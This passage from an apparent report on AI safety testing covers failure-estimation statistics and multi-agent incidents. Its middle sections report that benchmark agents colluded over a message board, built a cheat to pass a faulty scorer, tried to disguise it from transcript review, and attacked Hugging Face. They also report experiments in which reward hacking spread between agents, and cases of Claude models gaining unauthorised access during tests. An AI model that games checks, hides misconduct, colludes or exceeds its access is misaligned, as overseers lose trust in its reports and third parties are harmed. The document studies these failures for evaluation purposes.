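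Two search methods that use the same oracle both miss any failure the oracle doesn't recognize. That is why neither rollouts nor red-teaming could find region 3 of the email assistant, the replies that reveal too much about the user's finances. A public contest judged by the same oracle would miss them too. The cross-method tables for red-team models have the same weakness because each table relied on one classifier.

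Models can often recognise staged tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Most tests also examine only one agent at a time, and two investigations in 2026 showed what such tests can miss.

### Failures that take more than one agent

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study what the agents had written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files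 on a message board in about five days. Around 700 joined the attack.

Most of these agents had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on any task, then spent days trying to make it look legitimate because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the transcript check, so the scorer would have counted the cheats as successes.

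The group achieved things no agent could have done alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Tests with one agent therefore have a detection rate of zero for this kind of failure, however many the developer runs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

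Single-agent tests could still have given some warning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A developer could have seen that tendency by giving one agent an impossible task. The incident also doesn't show how strongly agents influence each other, since agents already looking for ways to cheat may have been easy to persuade.

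*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this influence in experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to pass the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated, with each figure based on 78 agents.

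| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

In another experiment, Luna cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone. Much of the difference between 7% and 44% seems to come from a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

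Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected or accepted code also cheated. A developer with an almost perfect oracle may therefore still have a growing problem if other agents can still read the failures.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results don't show how often agents in real use would start cheating this way on their own.

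If a company deploys agents in teams, each agent's input includes what the other agents have written. Rollouts of single agents don't sample that deployment distribution, so applying the 3/n rule to them doesn't bound the team's failure rate.

### Counting the failures seen once

For failures that a search can reach, the Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind:

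chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 attacks on the email assistant reveal 12 kinds of failure, and five of these appeared once, the next attack has about a 0.5% chance of revealing a thirteenth.

The reason is that a kind with detection rate dᵢ appears exactly once in n tests with probability n dᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by n gives

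Σ dᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The true chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is Σ dᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ⁿ, which is almost the same. Estimating it does not require knowing the detection rates dᵢ or the number of kinds.

With random rollouts, dᵢ equals qᵢ, and the sum is also the expected failure rate after perfect fixes. In the earlier program, 1,000 failure regions each cause a failure once in a million uses. About 90 of these regions would appear exactly once in 100,000 rollouts. Dividing 90 by 100,000 gives 0.0009, the failure rate that would remain after the developer fixed everything the rollouts had found.

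With other methods, the estimate describes what the search will find next, which may differ greatly from what users will experience. In the "debugger's nightmare", where a red team found dozens of rare failures and probably missed the common one, the estimate after 500 tests would average about 6%, ten times the true remaining failure rate. For the email assistant after 1,000 red-team attacks, the estimate would average about 0.04%, but users would meet a failure in 0.47% of uses.

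A search that has found no failures gives an estimate of zero, which isn't much help. For fuzzing, Böhme's *STADS* (2018) instead counts the different behaviours, or "species", that the inputs produce, such as the branches of code they reach. An unseen bug would be a new species, so the next input can't be more likely to find one than to find any new species. If 20 branches have each been reached once in a million inputs, the bound is about 0.00002. This bound applies only to errors in the fuzzer's search space. For example, running the old NSS harnesses on a thousand more machines would have lowered the bound without building the oversized signature.

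Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certifiers set limits on this residual risk, as they might for a bridge or an aircraft part. The estimate would apply to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. Böhme also calls for methods that work when the current assumptions fail. One such assumption is that the chance of finding each species stays fixed, which isn't true of most fuzzers or red-team models.

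With language models, it is also hard to decide what counts as one kind of failure. If every new wording is a new kind, nearly every successful attack is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is close to the attack success rate. If all prompt injections count as one kind, the estimate soon drops to zero. Jones and colleagues' forecasts avoid this problem because they extrapolate the probability of a harmful answer instead of counting kinds.

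Another approach is to fit a curve to the number of faults found so far, but of two curves that both fit well, one may give a finite total and the other none. Furia and colleagues tried nine types of curve on their 42 Eiffel classes, and the cubic polynomial in the logarithm of the number of tests was the best fit for 62% of the classes and among the best two for 90%. That curve never levels off, so a tester can use it to predict how many faults another million tests will find, but not how many exist. For Java, the better curves included one of the form ax/(x + B), which approaches a limit, a, that a tester could read as the total.

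### Comparing what two searches found

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish, estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. If one search finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults are in both lists, then

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

In the Eiffel study, users had reported 25 faults in a set of classes. The AutoTest tool found 268 faults in the same classes, including four of those 25. If the users' faults are typical, AutoTest finds 4/25, or 16%, of all faults in these classes, and the total is 268 / 0.16 = 1,675. Excluding the 183 debatable file and directory faults leaves 85 and lowers the total to 85 / 0.16, or about 531, if all four shared faults are among those 85.

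Four is a small number to base this estimate on. If the users' faults were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for AutoTest's share would be about 4.5% to 36%, and the total could be from about 240 to 1,900.

The formula also assumes that a fault one method finds is no more or less likely than others to be found by the second method. Let f(i) and g(i) be the chances that the two methods find fault i, and N the true total. With plenty of data, the estimate comes to about

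N × mean(f) mean(g) / [mean(f) mean(g) + cov(f, g)].

The covariance is the same as the covariance between the methods' difficulty functions. A positive covariance makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low, while a negative one makes the estimate too high.

The railway-signalling experiment can show the size of this error because the experimenters knew each program had eight faults. The table gives the total number of faults that capture–recapture would estimate from the miss rates Littlewood and colleagues report.

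| People compared | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Two testers | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| One checker and one tester | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| True number of faults | 8 | 8 |

Two people using the same method always underestimate how many faults a program has, because they find the same easy ones and conclude that few others exist. Language models can make this error larger. Based on the overlaps in Paina and colleagues' study of bug finding, comparing two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna would give an estimated total number of bugs about a sixth as large as comparing Luna with the maintainers.

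AutoTest and the users seem to have been good at finding different kinds of fault, so the estimate of 531 may be too high. But faults that neither could find would make it too low, since adding 100 of them to the library would not change any of the three numbers in the formula.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Capture–recapture estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, which looks reassuring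 because it would mean that none are left.

That may well be right for the transcripts Anthropic searched. But both searches looked for runs with internet access and relied on AI to read them, so both could easily miss the same incident. The four also don't include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

### Leaving one method out of training

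These estimators approximate how many failures a search has missed in the current system. To measure how far training removes failures that the search missed, a developer could leave one method out of training and use it only for testing, ideally repeating this for each method.

Suppose the methods are random rollouts, a red-team model, a gradient-based attack and human testers. The developer searches the original model with all four, then trains five copies of it. The developer trains one copy on failures from all four methods and each of the others on failures from three methods. All four methods then search each copy, and the original, from scratch. The results fill a table with six rows, one for each model, and four columns, one for each method.

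In the human column, people might succeed on 40% of tasks against the original model, 15% against the copy that never trained on human attacks, and 5% against the copy that trained on everything. The drop from 40% to 15% would come from training on the other methods' failures, and the further drop to 5% from adding human attacks. If the last two figures were equal, the developer could stop paying people for training data, though human attackers would still be useful as testers.

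For a fair comparison, the training sets need to be the same size, and an oracle that none of the searches used should judge the final tests. The testers also have to run new attacks on the finished copies, instead of replaying old prompts as Yun and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues did.

The full design needs five training runs, four searches for training failures and 24 searches for the table. Running it three times, to allow for chance, takes 15 training runs and 84 searches. Human testers do a quarter of these searches, and the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied took 464 people three weeks. Randomly assigning the people in one contest to the six models would save time and stop them from practising on one copy before attacking the next. On a small open model, the automated searches might take a day each. With an attacker as large as GPT-Red, the full table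 would be extremely expensive. A developer who can afford only two training runs could train one copy on failures from every method and another on failures from all but the method that seems most different from the others, then compare the two.

Testing teams of agents is expensive too. Each network in Vaid's experiments needed 256 agents, and Wijk and colleagues estimate they spent about $400,000 in API credits just analysing the Hugging Face incident.

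### Dividing the budget

An even split suits equally effective methods, and Littlewood and colleagues suggest making unequal ones equal by giving the weaker method more time. If a developer can afford only two of several equally effective methods, the best pair is the one whose difficulty functions are furthest apart. The squared distance between methods A and B is

mean[(a − b)²] = mean(a²) + mean(b²) − 2 mean(ab).

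When the first two terms on the right are fixed, a larger distance means a smaller mean(ab), the share of faults that both methods miss. In the railway experiment, the squared distance between checking and testing was 0.12 for Program 1 and 0.23 for Program 2, and combining the two methods helped more for Program 2.

Developers who lack such data can use Good–Turing while they search. Suppose 10,000 rollouts at €0.05 each have revealed two kinds of failure exactly once, and 1,000 attacks at €2 each have revealed five kinds exactly once. The next attack is 25 times as likely as the next rollout to find a new kind of failure. But at these rates, finding one costs about €250 with rollouts and €400 with attacks, so the next euro should go to rollouts. This rule counts a trivial failure the same as one that empties an account, and following it alone could lead to the debugger's nightmare. A sensible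 developer would set aside some money for rollouts whatever the rule recommends, and some for attacks that would do serious harm if they succeeded.

Spending money on a better oracle may prevent more failures than changing the split between rollouts and attacks. With 1,000 tests on the email assistant, moving from an even split to 800 rollouts and 200 attacks prevented about 37 failures per million uses. If the oracle could recognise replies that reveal too much, the same 800 rollouts would have a 55% chance of finding region 3, and fixing it would prevent about 550 failures per million on average.

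### How confident was an outside evaluator?

For failures as rare and serious as an AI system working against its developers, there may be no cases to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead uses several kinds of evidence to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, an examination of the training Anthropic actually used, and tests of the finished models. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

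METR examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They weren't confident that the methods behind Anthropic's report would have detected a higher risk, and they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

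The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says there were no redactions and none of its conclusions changed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives her personal view that the wider problem is a lack of settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the remaining risk is low, developers will need a different reason once their models become more capable.
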